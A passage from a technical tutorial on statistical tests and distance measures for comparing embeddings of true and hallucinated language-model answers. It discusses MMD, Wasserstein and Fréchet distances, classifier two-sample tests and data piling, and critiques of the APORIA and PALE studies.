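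MMD loses power for the same reason. Reddi and colleagues calculate that, with the median rule for the width and a fixed shift, MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/d, while the random error of its estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. They trace the belief that MMD works well in high dimensions partly to a theorem that bounds its estimation error independently of dimension. That bound doesn't ensure power, because MMD² can be even smaller than the error.

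Faster versions of MMD can have much less power. Ramdas and colleagues derived the power of a version that uses each answer only once, so its computing time grows linearly with the number of answers. If the group means are one standard deviation apart in 384 dimensions, their formula shows that this version needs about 19,000 answers per group for 80% power. The test on the distance between the means, which uses all pairs, needs about 150.

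Under fair alternatives, the added coordinates contain only noise, but an encoder may spread a difference over many coordinates. If the centres differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 384 coordinates, a test on a single coordinate has 8% power and a test on all of them has 90% power. Whether extra dimensions help therefore depends on how much of the difference they contain.

### What kernel tests detect in high dimensions

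Distance concentration also limits the kinds of difference that a kernel test can detect. Energy distance uses the square root of the squared distance. In the round cloud, about 95% of squared distances lie between 657 and 879, and over that range the square root differs from a straight line by less than 0.08. The Gaussian kernel at the median width is also nearly linear over that range. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, note that MMD with a kernel exactly linear in the squared distance becomes the Chen–Qin statistic, which compares only the centres.

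The kernel still responds to a difference in total variance, because that difference makes the distances within each group and between the groups concentrate around different values. Finer differences affect MMD only through the slight curvature of the kernel. Yan and Zhang worked out how many answers, N, the test needs in order to detect these finer differences.

| N grows more slowly than | Value for d = 384 | What MMD mainly detects |
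|---|---|---|
| √d | 20 | Differences in means and total variances |
| d^(3/2) | 7,500 | Differences in means and covariances |
| d^(7/2) | 1.1 billion | Differences in the first four moments |

The first moments are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher moments describe features such as skewness. With 150 answers, APORIA falls between the first two rows. These thresholds give rates of growth without the constants, so we cannot tell from them what a test will detect in a particular data set.

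The number of answers can determine whether a test detects a difference. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, consider groups with equal centres but different covariances. The power of their test approaches 1 if the dimension grows slowly enough relative to the number of answers. They contrast this with *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019), which analyses permutation tests when the dimension grows much faster. The power of those tests against some of the same differences is no better than their false-positive rate.

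In two dimensions, MMD with a width of 0.3 easily distinguishes the toy case's round cloud from its four tight clumps. Adding 382 coordinates of independent noise with standard deviation 1 raises typical distances to about 27.7, so at a width of 0.3 the similarity between any two points is practically zero. At a width near 27.7 the kernel blurs the clumps together, and widths in between fail as well. The distributions still differ and MMD is still positive, but no realistic number of answers would be enough to detect the difference.

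Power calculations for high dimensions usually rely on a normal approximation. *A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the groups differ, the estimate of MMD² can instead have an asymmetric distribution with a larger variance than classical theory predicts. Analysts can check a planned study's power by simulation, preferably with real embeddings.

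### Uneven variance in real embeddings

Yan and Zhang assume that no single direction accounts for a large share of the variance. Many embeddings violate this assumption. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the largest share of variance in any one coordinate for 19 encoders. In an embedding of 384 coordinates with equal variances, that share would be 0.26%. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if the share exceeds 1%, and nine of the 19 encoders met that threshold.

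Eight of the nine were language models not specially trained to compare sentences, including BERT and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The well-spread encoders included all-MiniLM-L6. The problem is therefore probably more serious for Ricco's 2025 study, which used BERT, than for APORIA, which used MiniLM. It may also affect studies of hidden states.

Even well-spread embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated how many dimensions the embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts occupy by comparing each text's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio of these distances is closer to 1 when the data occupy more dimensions. The estimates ranged from 11 to 81, for embeddings with up to 4,096 coordinates. The estimate was about 40 for E5-small, whose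 embeddings have 384 coordinates, like MiniLM's. Estimates also varied with the instruction given to the encoder, and gte-Qwen2's was 11 with instructions for clustering and 38 with instructions for judging similarity.

Both studies used varied texts. Answers to one question share a topic and often much of their wording, so they may vary along fewer directions still. An analyst can check this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. If the variances along them are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

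effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension equals d, the number of dimensions, when the embeddings vary equally in every direction, and 1 when all the variation lies along a line. If the embeddings are normally distributed, it determines how closely the distances between them cluster around their average. The standard deviation of these distances is about 4% of their average when the effective dimension is 384, and 16% when it is 20.

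A low effective dimension helps only if the groups differ along the directions that vary most. Suppose one of the 384 coordinates has a variance of 384 and the others each have a variance of 1. The large coordinate then holds half the total variance, and the effective dimension is only 4. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, a test on the distance between the means will almost certainly detect a shift of one standard deviation along the large coordinate. But it has only about a 7% chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations along one of the others, compared with practically 100% if all the coordinates had the same variance. It usually misses this shift because the large coordinate contributes so much to every distance.

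One possible remedy is to use distances that give less weight to a few large coordinates. On the crowded encoders, Parupudi found that the Minkowski distances with p = 1 and p = 0.5 matched human judgements of similarity better than cosine similarity did. But in Ricco's 2025 study, the configurations with p = 0.5 barely beat chance on average at detecting false answers.

### What preprocessing can erase

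Analysts often transform embeddings before testing them. This can uncover a hidden difference, but each transformation can also remove one.

**Scaling to unit length** divides each vector by its length and keeps only its direction. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the first principal component of embeddings from the model DeBERTa correlated over 90% with vector length, so scaling should remove much of that component's influence. But scaling can also erase a difference between groups. Two round clouds centred on the origin become identical after scaling, even if one was twice as spread out as the other. Scaling also doesn't always fix crowding. In Parupudi's experiments, other distances kept their advantage over cosine similarity on crowded encoders when all vectors had length 1.

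Scaling embeddings to unit length can also turn a difference in spread into a difference between centres. The total variance of a group of unit vectors is 1 − |mean|², so two groups with different total variances must have different means. If the mean vectors point the same way but have lengths 0.9 and 0.7, the centres are 0.2 apart only because one group is more scattered. A significant difference between the centres of scaled embeddings therefore doesn't show that the original centres differ.

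**Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, it equals half their squared Euclidean distance. Energy distance computed with cosine distance therefore equals the squared distance between the two groups' means after scaling. The test cannot detect a difference in shape between groups whose scaled vectors have the same mean, however many answers it uses.

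One way to use **principal components** is to remove the largest ones. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes this remedy along with subtracting the common mean. When Parupudi did this to encoders whose embeddings were crowded together, cosine similarity recovered most of its lost performance. But if the true and hallucinated groups are far apart, the first component may lie along the line between their centres, and removing it would erase the difference.

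The other way is to keep only the largest components, which discards any difference in the rest. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that cutting embeddings to eight numbers barely reduced two encoders' performance at classifying texts, for instance by sentiment. Their performance at judging how similar two sentences are fell more quickly. They kept the first eight coordinates, but principal components gave similar trends. Distinguishing true and hallucinated answers that differ only in a name is probably more like judging similarity than classifying texts.

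**Whitening** rescales the principal components to equal variance, which stops a few directions from dominating. It also magnifies directions that contain little but noise, and it removes differences in variance if the analyst whitens each group separately. With few answers, it can erase every difference between the groups. If the deviations of 150 answers from their mean span 149 dimensions, the most possible, whitening with their own covariance matrix puts every pair √298 (about 17.3) apart. Every labelling then gives the same distances, so p = 1. The analyst can avoid this by estimating the covariance matrix from a large separate set of answers.

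**Random projection** maps the embeddings onto a few random directions. With ten directions and 150 answers, Hotelling's test becomes possible. But ten random directions out of 384 keep on average only 2.6% of the squared distance between the centres. In the round-cloud example with centres one standard deviation apart, the power of the test on the distance between the means would typically fall from 21% to about 7%. The result also depends on which directions the analyst draws.

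Steps that use only the pooled vectors give the same output for every shuffle, so the analyst can do them once. Any step that uses the labels must be repeated for every shuffle, such as finding the separating direction that raised APORIA's ratio to 7.26. If 150 embeddings in 384 dimensions are in general position, projecting them onto some direction puts all the true answers at one point and all the hallucinated ones at another, even when the labels are meaningless. An analyst who finds that direction once and then shuffles the labels without finding it again will almost always get the smallest possible p-value.

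An analyst who picks the number of components, or the transformation itself, to get the lowest p-value is also using the labels. They can fix these choices in advance or repeat the whole search for every shuffle of the labels, as MMDAgg does for kernel widths.

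## Which distance measures say how far apart the groups are?

A p-value does not measure how far apart true and hallucinated answers are. When each answer has a single score, a simple formula converts the test statistic into an effect size. For embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates, analysts can choose among several distances. With a few hundred answers, estimates of most of these distances are large even when the two groups have the same distribution.

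### Large t statistics, modest differences

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 5,000 questions about films and gave it facts that contained the answers. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if it matched the reference answer poorly, and gave each answer two scores.

- **Structural shortcut reliance (SSR)** is the share of the model's attention on facts that link the question directly to the correct answer, minus the share on the rest of the input.
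- **The semantic alignment score (SAS)** compares the hidden state of each answer token with embeddings of the supporting facts. It takes the highest cosine similarity for each token and averages over the tokens.

Both scores measure how an answer relates to its input, so neither measures the distance between two groups of answers. Both also require the correct answer, which the user of a detector would not have.

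Hallucinated answers had higher SSR (t = −3.31) and lower SAS (t = 10.96), with p-values below 0.001 and 10⁻²⁶. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Ignoring its sign, it follows from t and the group sizes:

d = |t| √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The researchers split the answers at the median of each score and found hallucination rates of 5.0%, 9.5%, 10.9% and 22.2% in the four quadrants. These rates and the correlation of −0.26 between the scores imply that about 11% of the answers were hallucinated. With groups that unequal, d is about 0.15 for SSR and 0.49 for SAS. If each group had 2,500 answers, d would be 0.09 for SSR and 0.31 for SAS.

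If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, a detector's AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.54 for SSR and 0.64 for SAS, close to the 0.55 and 0.63 that the study reports for detectors trained on one score alone. So a difference with p < 0.001 can be almost useless for telling true answers from hallucinated ones.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows the same contrast. The study pooled the entropy of every token, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and compared faithful with hallucinated texts in 80 combinations of model and data set. The difference was significant in 72 of them, but the median d was only 0.192. The median of the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions was 0.100. With groups of equal size, a gap of 0.1 means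 that the best single threshold classifies 55% of the tokens correctly. (The test also treats tokens from the same text as independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.)

### Wasserstein distance between clouds

For embeddings, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(F, G) = (min E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws X from F with draws Y from G. Order 1 is the least average distance that mass must move, and order 2 uses squared distances. For two samples of equal size, the computer searches for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. If the sizes differ, it divides each answer's mass among several partners.

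The Wasserstein distance is in the units of the embedding space and reflects differences in centre, spread and shape. If one distribution is a copy of the other moved by a vector m, the distance is exactly |m|. Weed and Bach (2017) point out in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that the distance is generally finite even when the distributions don't overlap.

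The order-2 Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate. Suppose the embeddings of 150 true answers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction in 384 dimensions, and we split them at random into two halves of 75. Both halves have the same distribution, so the real distance is zero. But two points from this distribution are typically 27.7 apart, and even the best pairing between the halves matches points that are only slightly closer, so the estimated distance is about 26. Shifting one half by three standard deviations, which leaves little overlap, raises the estimate by only 0.2. Even a large estimate is therefore not evidence of a difference by itself.

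*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains why adding answers reduces the error so little. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover a d-dimensional cloud grows like r^(−d). If r is below about n^(−1/d), balls around n sampled points therefore miss much of the cloud, and the missed mass has to move further than r to reach a sampled point. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives an upper bound with the same rate for distributions inside the unit cube in three or more dimensions, where the average order-1 error is at most a constant times √d · n^(−1/d).

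At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many answers, a factor of more than 10¹¹⁵ for d = 384. Weed and Bach prove that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than d. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimate an intrinsic dimension of 40 for one encoder with 384 coordinates, which still gives a factor of about a trillion. Their lowest estimate, 11, gives a factor of 2,048. The error can also fall faster at first if the answers form tight clumps. With four clumps, for example, it initially falls as it would for four points, so a modest sample may be enough to estimate the distribution to within about the width of a clump.

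Some studies use Wasserstein distances on hidden states to compare things other than the true and hallucinated groups. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) treats each answer as a set of token vectors and measures the distances between several answers to the same prompt. *CrossHallu* (2026) measures the distance between consecutive layers of a model. Those layer distances mostly reflected the model's architecture and were similar for hallucinated and other answers. Cosine similarity separated the two groups better.

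### Sliced and Sinkhorn distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance replaces one hard problem with many easy ones. The analyst draws a random direction, projects both groups onto it, and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two lists of numbers by sorting them. Averaging over directions gives

SW₂² = average over directions θ of W₂²(F_θ, G_θ),

where F_θ and G_θ are the projected distributions. Like energy distance, it is zero only if F = G.

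Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, studied log-concave distributions, a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal. For distances of orders 1 and 2, the error in estimating the distance from n samples shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. This error depends on the largest variance in any direction, not on the number of dimensions. They also found that extra dimensions can reduce the error from averaging over a limited number of directions.

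But averaging over projections also shrinks the measured difference between groups. Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019) note in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* that the squared sliced distance of order 2 is at most 1/d of the squared Wasserstein distance. A shift of three standard deviations in 384 dimensions gives a sliced distance of only 0.15. The shift raises the estimated sliced distance between the two random halves from about 0.27 to 0.31. That is about 15%, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary Wasserstein distance, but the estimate is still well above zero without any shift.

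A variant called max-sliced distance uses the largest distance across all directions instead of the average. This avoids the dilution from averaging, but Nietert and colleagues' error bound for this variant grows with dimension.

Sinkhorn distance, which Marco Cuturi introduced to machine learning in 2013, keeps all the dimensions but blurs the pairing. Let tᵢⱼ be the mass that moves from true answer i to hallucinated answer j, and cᵢⱼ the distance between them. The computer minimises

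Σ tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ + ε Σ tᵢⱼ log(n₁n₂tᵢⱼ).

The second term penalises plans that send an answer's mass to only a few partners. The algorithm finds the solution by starting from the weights exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε) and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until every answer has the right total mass. This is much faster than an exact search.

With the penalty, even the distance from a group to itself is positive. Analysts correct for this by subtracting half of each group's self-distance from the distance between the groups, which gives the Sinkhorn divergence. As the penalty's weight ε approaches zero, the divergence approaches the order-1 Wasserstein distance and has the same estimation problem. As ε grows, it approaches half the energy distance, which is easier to estimate but less sensitive to fine detail. The choice of ε matters as much as the width of a kernel, and the analyst should fix it without looking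 at the labels.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares densities instead of moving mass:

KL(F‖G) = ∫ f log(f/g).

It is infinite if F puts mass where G has none, and swapping F and G usually changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture, M:

JS = ½ KL(F‖M) + ½ KL(G‖M).

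With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. If the groups are equally large, it is the average amount of information that an embedding gives about whether its answer is true or hallucinated.

For answers to a single question, however, F and G may have no points in common. The true KL divergence is then infinite and the true JS divergence is exactly 1 bit, no matter how close the two groups are. Any other value comes from smoothing the data or simplifying them, as Ricco's team did in 2025 when they computed KL between lists of distances.

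Estimates from samples have the same problem. Cutting each of 384 coordinates into two intervals gives 2³⁸⁴ cells, so in the round cloud almost every answer has its own cell. Two random halves of one group then appear not to overlap, and the estimated JS is 1 bit. Replacing each answer with a smooth bump avoids empty cells, but the result then depends largely on the width of the bumps.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid estimating the densities directly. If ρᵢ is the distance from true answer i to the nearest other true answer, and νᵢ its distance to the nearest hallucinated one, then

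KL(F‖G) ≈ (d/n₁) Σ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log(n₂/(n₁ − 1)).

The factor d magnifies small errors in the ratios. In 384 dimensions, a 1% error changes the estimate by 3.8, while a real shift of three standard deviations contributes only 4.5. If true answers repeat, some ρᵢ are zero and the estimate becomes infinite. The Wasserstein distance can be estimated from samples without smoothing, which Manole and colleagues consider an advantage.

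### Fréchet distance and Mahalanobis distance

An analyst can simplify the problem by fitting a normal distribution to each group. *Statistical optimal transport* derives the order-2 Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with means μ₁, μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁, Σ₂:

W₂² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½].

This is the squared Fréchet distance, which researchers often use to compare generated images with real ones. It depends only on centres and covariances, so it is zero between the round cloud and the four clumps from the toy case.

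The Fréchet distance formula doesn't invert a covariance matrix, so software returns a value even for a small number of answers. But a covariance matrix estimated from 75 answers has rank 74 at most, so it has no variance in at least 310 of the 384 directions. The two random halves vary along largely different directions, which increases the distance between them. Their squared Fréchet distance is about 500, although the population value is zero. Each half would need about 75,000 answers to bring it below 1.

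The Mahalanobis distance between two groups assumes that they share a covariance matrix Σ:

D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂).

The Mahalanobis distance D extends Cohen's d to vectors. For groups of n₁ and n₂ answers, Hotelling's T² is the square of the estimated D multiplied by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). D is easy to interpret because, if both groups are normal with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best boundary between groups of equal size misclassifies a fraction Φ(−D/2) of the answers. With 150 answers in 384 dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so D cannot be calculated. Keeping only ten principal components solves this, but with 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, the estimated D would be about 0.7 even if the groups did not differ.

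A distance that assumes a shared covariance matrix can miss differences between the groups, as it does in the structured-knowledge study. Combining the differences of 0.15 and 0.49, with their correlation of −0.26, gives a D of about 0.49, no more than SAS alone. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.64, but Li, Han and colleagues report 0.83 for a decision-tree model that uses both scores. One possible reason is that the direction of the association between SSR and hallucination depended on SAS, which a difference between means cannot capture. Among answers with low SAS, hallucination was more common when SSR was low (22.2% against 10.9%), but among those with high SAS it was more common when SSR was high (9.5% against 5.0%).

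### PALE and the assumption of normality

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, built a detector called PALE on the assumption that both groups are normal. They prompted Claude to write true and hallucinated answers, passed these through the model under study, and fitted a normal distribution to each group's hidden states. A new answer z gets the score

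δ = MD(z, hallucinated) − MD(z, true),

where MD is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the centre of a group, using that group's own covariance matrix. A high δ means that the answer lies relatively close to the true group. (The paper's text reads a high δ as a sign of hallucination, which contradicts its formula.)

With Llama 3.1, the AUC of δ ranged from 0.58 on CoQA to 0.85 on TyDi QA. On CoQA, perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable a text is under the model, had a higher AUC of 0.70. The AUC of δ measures how well it ranks answers, not whether the groups are normally distributed. The main text reports no check of normality.

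Because of this assumption, δ can be zero for every answer even when the groups barely overlap. This would happen if one group were the round cloud and the other the four clumps, because the two fitted distributions would be identical.

The fitted distributions also vary in far fewer directions than real data would. PALE keeps five singular vectors per group, so each covariance matrix has a rank of at most five, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each distribution is therefore confined to a subspace of at most five dimensions, and almost every new answer lies outside it. The covariance matrix also has no inverse, and the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, ignores all directions outside the subspace, including any in which the group centres differ.

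Even for normally distributed groups, the optimal score for ranking answers is the difference between the squared distances, not δ. An answer at distances 3 and 1 from the hallucinated and true groups has a δ of 2, and one at distances 6 and 4.5 has a δ of 1.5. Their differences in squared distance are 8 and 15.75, so the order reverses.

Researchers could test the assumption on answers they left out of the fit. If a group is normally distributed in the five dimensions, its squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 5, and 5% of them exceed 11.1. A much larger share would indicate heavy tails or separate clumps. The test should include the model's own hallucinations, because Claude's invented answers may be distributed differently.

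### Baselines and bootstrap intervals

Chance alone produces a positive distance, so an estimate needs a baseline. The simplest is the distance between random halves of one group, but it can mislead in two ways. Splitting 29 true answers leaves groups of 14 and 15, which differ more by chance than groups of 29 and 121. The baseline also depends on which group is split. Suppose the hallucinated cloud has the same centre as the true one but a standard deviation of 1.2. With samples of 75, the estimated Wasserstein distance is about 26 between two true samples, 29 between a true and a hallucinated sample, and 31 between two hallucinated samples. Splitting the hallucinated group would therefore give a baseline larger than the distance between the groups, even though their spreads differ.

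Shuffling the labels keeps the group sizes and also gives a valid p-value. In APORIA, Ricco and colleagues report an observed average three times the shuffled average. Such a ratio is not an effect size, because the shuffled average shrinks as the number of answers grows, which raises the ratio even if the real difference stays the same. For squared distances between means, it is better to subtract the part due to chance, as the Chen–Qin statistic does.

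A bootstrap interval is meant to show how precise an estimate is. The analyst draws answers with replacement from each group, recomputes the distance many times, and reports the middle 95% of the results. This can fail badly for distances, because resampling adds the part due to chance a second time. The squared distance between the means of the two random halves averages about 10, although the true value is zero. The bootstrap values then average about 20, and the interval runs from roughly 17 to 24, which excludes both the true value and the estimate itself.

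An interval that excludes zero is not a substitute for a test. Manole and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works for the sliced distance when the two distributions differ and certain projections have densities, but repeated answers violate the density condition. They also construct intervals that are valid for any sample size, though these are longer when the distance may be close to zero.

The last column of the table gives the approximate estimate for two random halves of 75 answers from the round cloud in 384 dimensions, where every true value is zero.

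| Measure | Responds to | Main requirement or weakness | Estimate for two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 2 | Any difference | Enough answers for the intrinsic dimension | 26 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, order 2 | Any difference, diluted over directions | Many random directions | 0.27 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | Any difference, with fine detail blurred | A choice of ε | Depends on ε |
| KL divergence | Ratio of densities | Overlap and a density estimate | Infinite with a fine histogram |
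| JS divergence | Overlap, not distance | A density estimate | 1 bit with a fine histogram |
| Fréchet | Centres and covariances | Far more answers than dimensions | 22 |
| Mahalanobis | Centres, relative to spread | A shared, invertible covariance matrix | Undefined |

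## Does a classifier that separates the groups prove a difference?

Distances between sets of embeddings are hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. Instead, one can train a classifier to tell true answers from hallucinated ones and count its errors. If it beats chance on answers it has not seen, the two distributions, F and G, differ, and if it makes few errors on them, the groups barely overlap. Its accuracy on the training answers supports neither conclusion, because with 150 answers in 384 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the answers were assigned to them at random.

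### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the test in five steps.

1. Take equal numbers of answers from both groups, and label one group 0 and the other 1.
2. Split the answers at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Compute its held-out accuracy, the share of test answers it classifies correctly.
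5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If F = G, an embedding carries no information about its label, so the classifier has a 50% chance of classifying each held-out answer correctly, whatever it has learned. The number of correct classifications then follows a binomial distribution. With 50 held-out answers, the classifier must get at least 32 right for a p-value below 0.05.

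If the classifier's accuracy on new answers is ½ + ε, and n is the number of held-out answers, the power at the 5% level is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82)/√(¼ − ε²)).

If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, a test on 50 held-out answers has only 41% power to detect that it beats chance. Reaching 80% power takes about 150 held-out answers, the total APORIA collected per question. Training on more answers improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test.

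The method's advantage is that the classifier learns which features matter. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning. Their neural-network test detected the difference in every run, and a test based on MMD detected it in 91% of runs. An analyst can also see what distinguishes the groups by reading the answers that the classifier labels most confidently.

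The binomial formula requires groups of equal size. With 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, a rule that labels every answer "hallucinated" is right 81% of the time without using the embeddings. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of true answers classified as true and the share of hallucinated answers classified as hallucinated, so a rule that always gives the same label scores 50%. To get a p-value, the analyst can keep the trained classifier fixed, shuffle the labels of the held-out answers and recompute the balanced accuracy.

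Repeating the random split makes the estimate steadier but adds no new answers. Ricco and colleagues used 20 splits per question and tested on a third of the answers each time, which gives about 1,000 classifications per question, but of only 150 different answers. A valid test would repeat the training and testing on all 20 splits after each shuffle of the labels.

Accuracy also discards information. Suppose a classifier gives some answers a 10% probability of being true and others a 40% probability. It labels them all as hallucinated, so it is no more accurate than the constant rule, even though its probabilities may be informative. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses these probabilities to build a test. At any point in the embedding space, the ratio of the densities of F and G equals the odds that an answer there is true, multiplied by a known constant determined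 by the group sizes.

### From accuracy to overlap

Balanced accuracy also gives a lower limit on how far apart F and G are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that F and G assign to the same region. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let A be the region where a classifier labels answers as true. It is right about a share F(A) of the true answers and 1 − G(A) of the hallucinated ones, so its balanced accuracy is

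a = ½[F(A) + 1 − G(A)].

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = F(A) − G(A), which cannot exceed the total variation distance. A balanced accuracy of 80% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.6.

This limit applies to the classifier's real accuracy, which the analyst can only estimate. If a classifier correctly labels 8 of 10 held-out true answers and 32 of 40 hallucinated ones, the estimated limit is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.14.

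A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance between the groups. A classifier may fail to separate them because they are alike, because it had too few training answers, or because it draws the wrong kind of boundary. In the toy case of a round cloud and four tight clumps, the best straight line has a balanced accuracy of about 64%, which implies a distance of at least 0.28. A rule that draws a circle around each clump has a balanced accuracy of 96%, which raises the limit to 0.92, so an analyst who tried only straight lines would greatly underestimate the difference.

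The total variation distance between true and hallucinated answers to a single question may be exactly 1, because identical texts normally get the same label. Held-out accuracy is then more useful, because it measures how much of the difference a classifier can learn from a limited number of labelled answers.

### Fisher's discriminant and data piling

APORIA's classifier starts from a method that R. A. Fisher published in 1936. It looks for the direction w along which the group means are furthest apart relative to the spread within the groups, by maximising

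J(w) = (wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂))² / (wᵀS_W w).

The group means are μ₁ and μ₂, and the within-group scatter matrix S_W sums the squares and products of the answers' deviations from their group means. The direction that best separates the groups is S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). The ordinary t statistic is largest along this direction, and its square there is Hotelling's T².

With 150 answers in 384 dimensions, S_W has no inverse. The usual remedy, which Ricco and colleagues adopt, is to add a small constant λ to each diagonal entry:

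v = (S_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

A very large λ makes v point along the line between the means, while a very small λ can give v large components in directions in which the answers happen not to vary.

There are at least 236 such directions, the same ones that rule out Hotelling's test. Along them, every answer lies exactly at its group's mean, but the two means nearly always differ somewhat. Projecting the answers onto the direction of that difference puts all the true answers at one point and all the hallucinated ones at another. Researchers call this data piling, as described in *diproperm* (2020), a paper on a statistics package.

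Piling doesn't depend on what the labels mean. To fit a labelling exactly, a linear rule must satisfy 150 equations, one per answer, and it has 385 adjustable numbers, one for each coordinate plus a constant. So a solution exists for every labelling unless the points are arranged unusually, for example when two identical embeddings have different labels. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that even with 770 points in 384 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two groups for half of all possible labellings.

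The classifier's scores cluster tightly within each group on the training answers, but they spread out on new answers. If the labels were random, even a classifier that made no errors on its training data would have a balanced accuracy of about 50% on new data.

### APORIA's rise from 1.13 to 7.26

In APORIA, the ratio of between-group to within-group distance rises from 1.13 to 7.26 when the embeddings are projected onto Fisher's direction, with λ = 1.2. Ricco and colleagues conclude that the projection makes the groups "consistently separable". But the paper doesn't describe using separate sets of answers to find the direction and to measure the distances for this ratio. It also doesn't compare the ratio with a shuffled-label baseline, which it uses only for Wasserstein distances in the original space.

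Such a baseline could be far above 1. Suppose 150 answers come from a spherical normal distribution in 384 dimensions, scaled so that two answers are typically 5 apart, which is within the range of distances the paper plots. Labelling 29 of them "true" at random gives a ratio of about 1.0 before projection and about 24 after projection with λ = 1.2. If the answers instead vary equally in only 40 dimensions, the ratio after projection is about 1.5. Real embeddings could lie anywhere between these cases, so we can't interpret 7.26 without a baseline from the real data.

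The held-out results suggest that much of the 7.26 comes from fitting. If the projected groups were normal with equal spread, a ratio of 7.26 would put their centres 8.2 standard deviations apart, and a boundary halfway between them would misclassify about one answer in 50,000. But APORIA's classifier, which uses the same kind of projection, misclassifies 12.8% of held-out answers. With 19% true answers, that error rate would correspond to a ratio of about 1.7. (This comparison is rough, because the ratio varies widely between questions and a few cleanly separated ones can raise the average.)

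The study's check on label errors doesn't resolve the problem, because Ricco and colleagues fitted the direction separately to each set of labels, and fitting raises the ratio even for meaningless labels. For one question, the ratio after projection was 4.81 with Claude's labels and 4.70 with Gemini's, which they take as evidence that the geometry is robust to annotation noise.

The direction-projection-permutation test (DiProPerm) provides the missing baseline. Wei, Lee and colleagues designed it in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) to check whether a difference that appears after projection is statistically significant. For APORIA, the procedure would be as follows.

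1. Find Fisher's direction with the real labels, project the answers and compute the ratio.
2. Shuffle the labels among the same model's answers to the same question.
3. Find a new direction for the shuffled labels, project again and recompute the ratio.
4. Repeat the last two steps at least 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled ratio is at least as large as the real one.

*Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) describes DiProPerm as a test of equal distributions or of equal means. As with other permutation tests, a rejection can result from unequal spread even if the means are equal.

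Alternatively, Ricco and colleagues could use two thirds of the answers to find the direction and compute the ratio on the rest. If there were no real difference between the groups, this held-out ratio would be close to 1.

### APORIA's accuracy and the majority baseline

For classification, the study does use held-out answers. Its average accuracy is 87.2% and its average F1 score is 90.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that belong to the positive class, with recall, the share of the positive class that the classifier flags:

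F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

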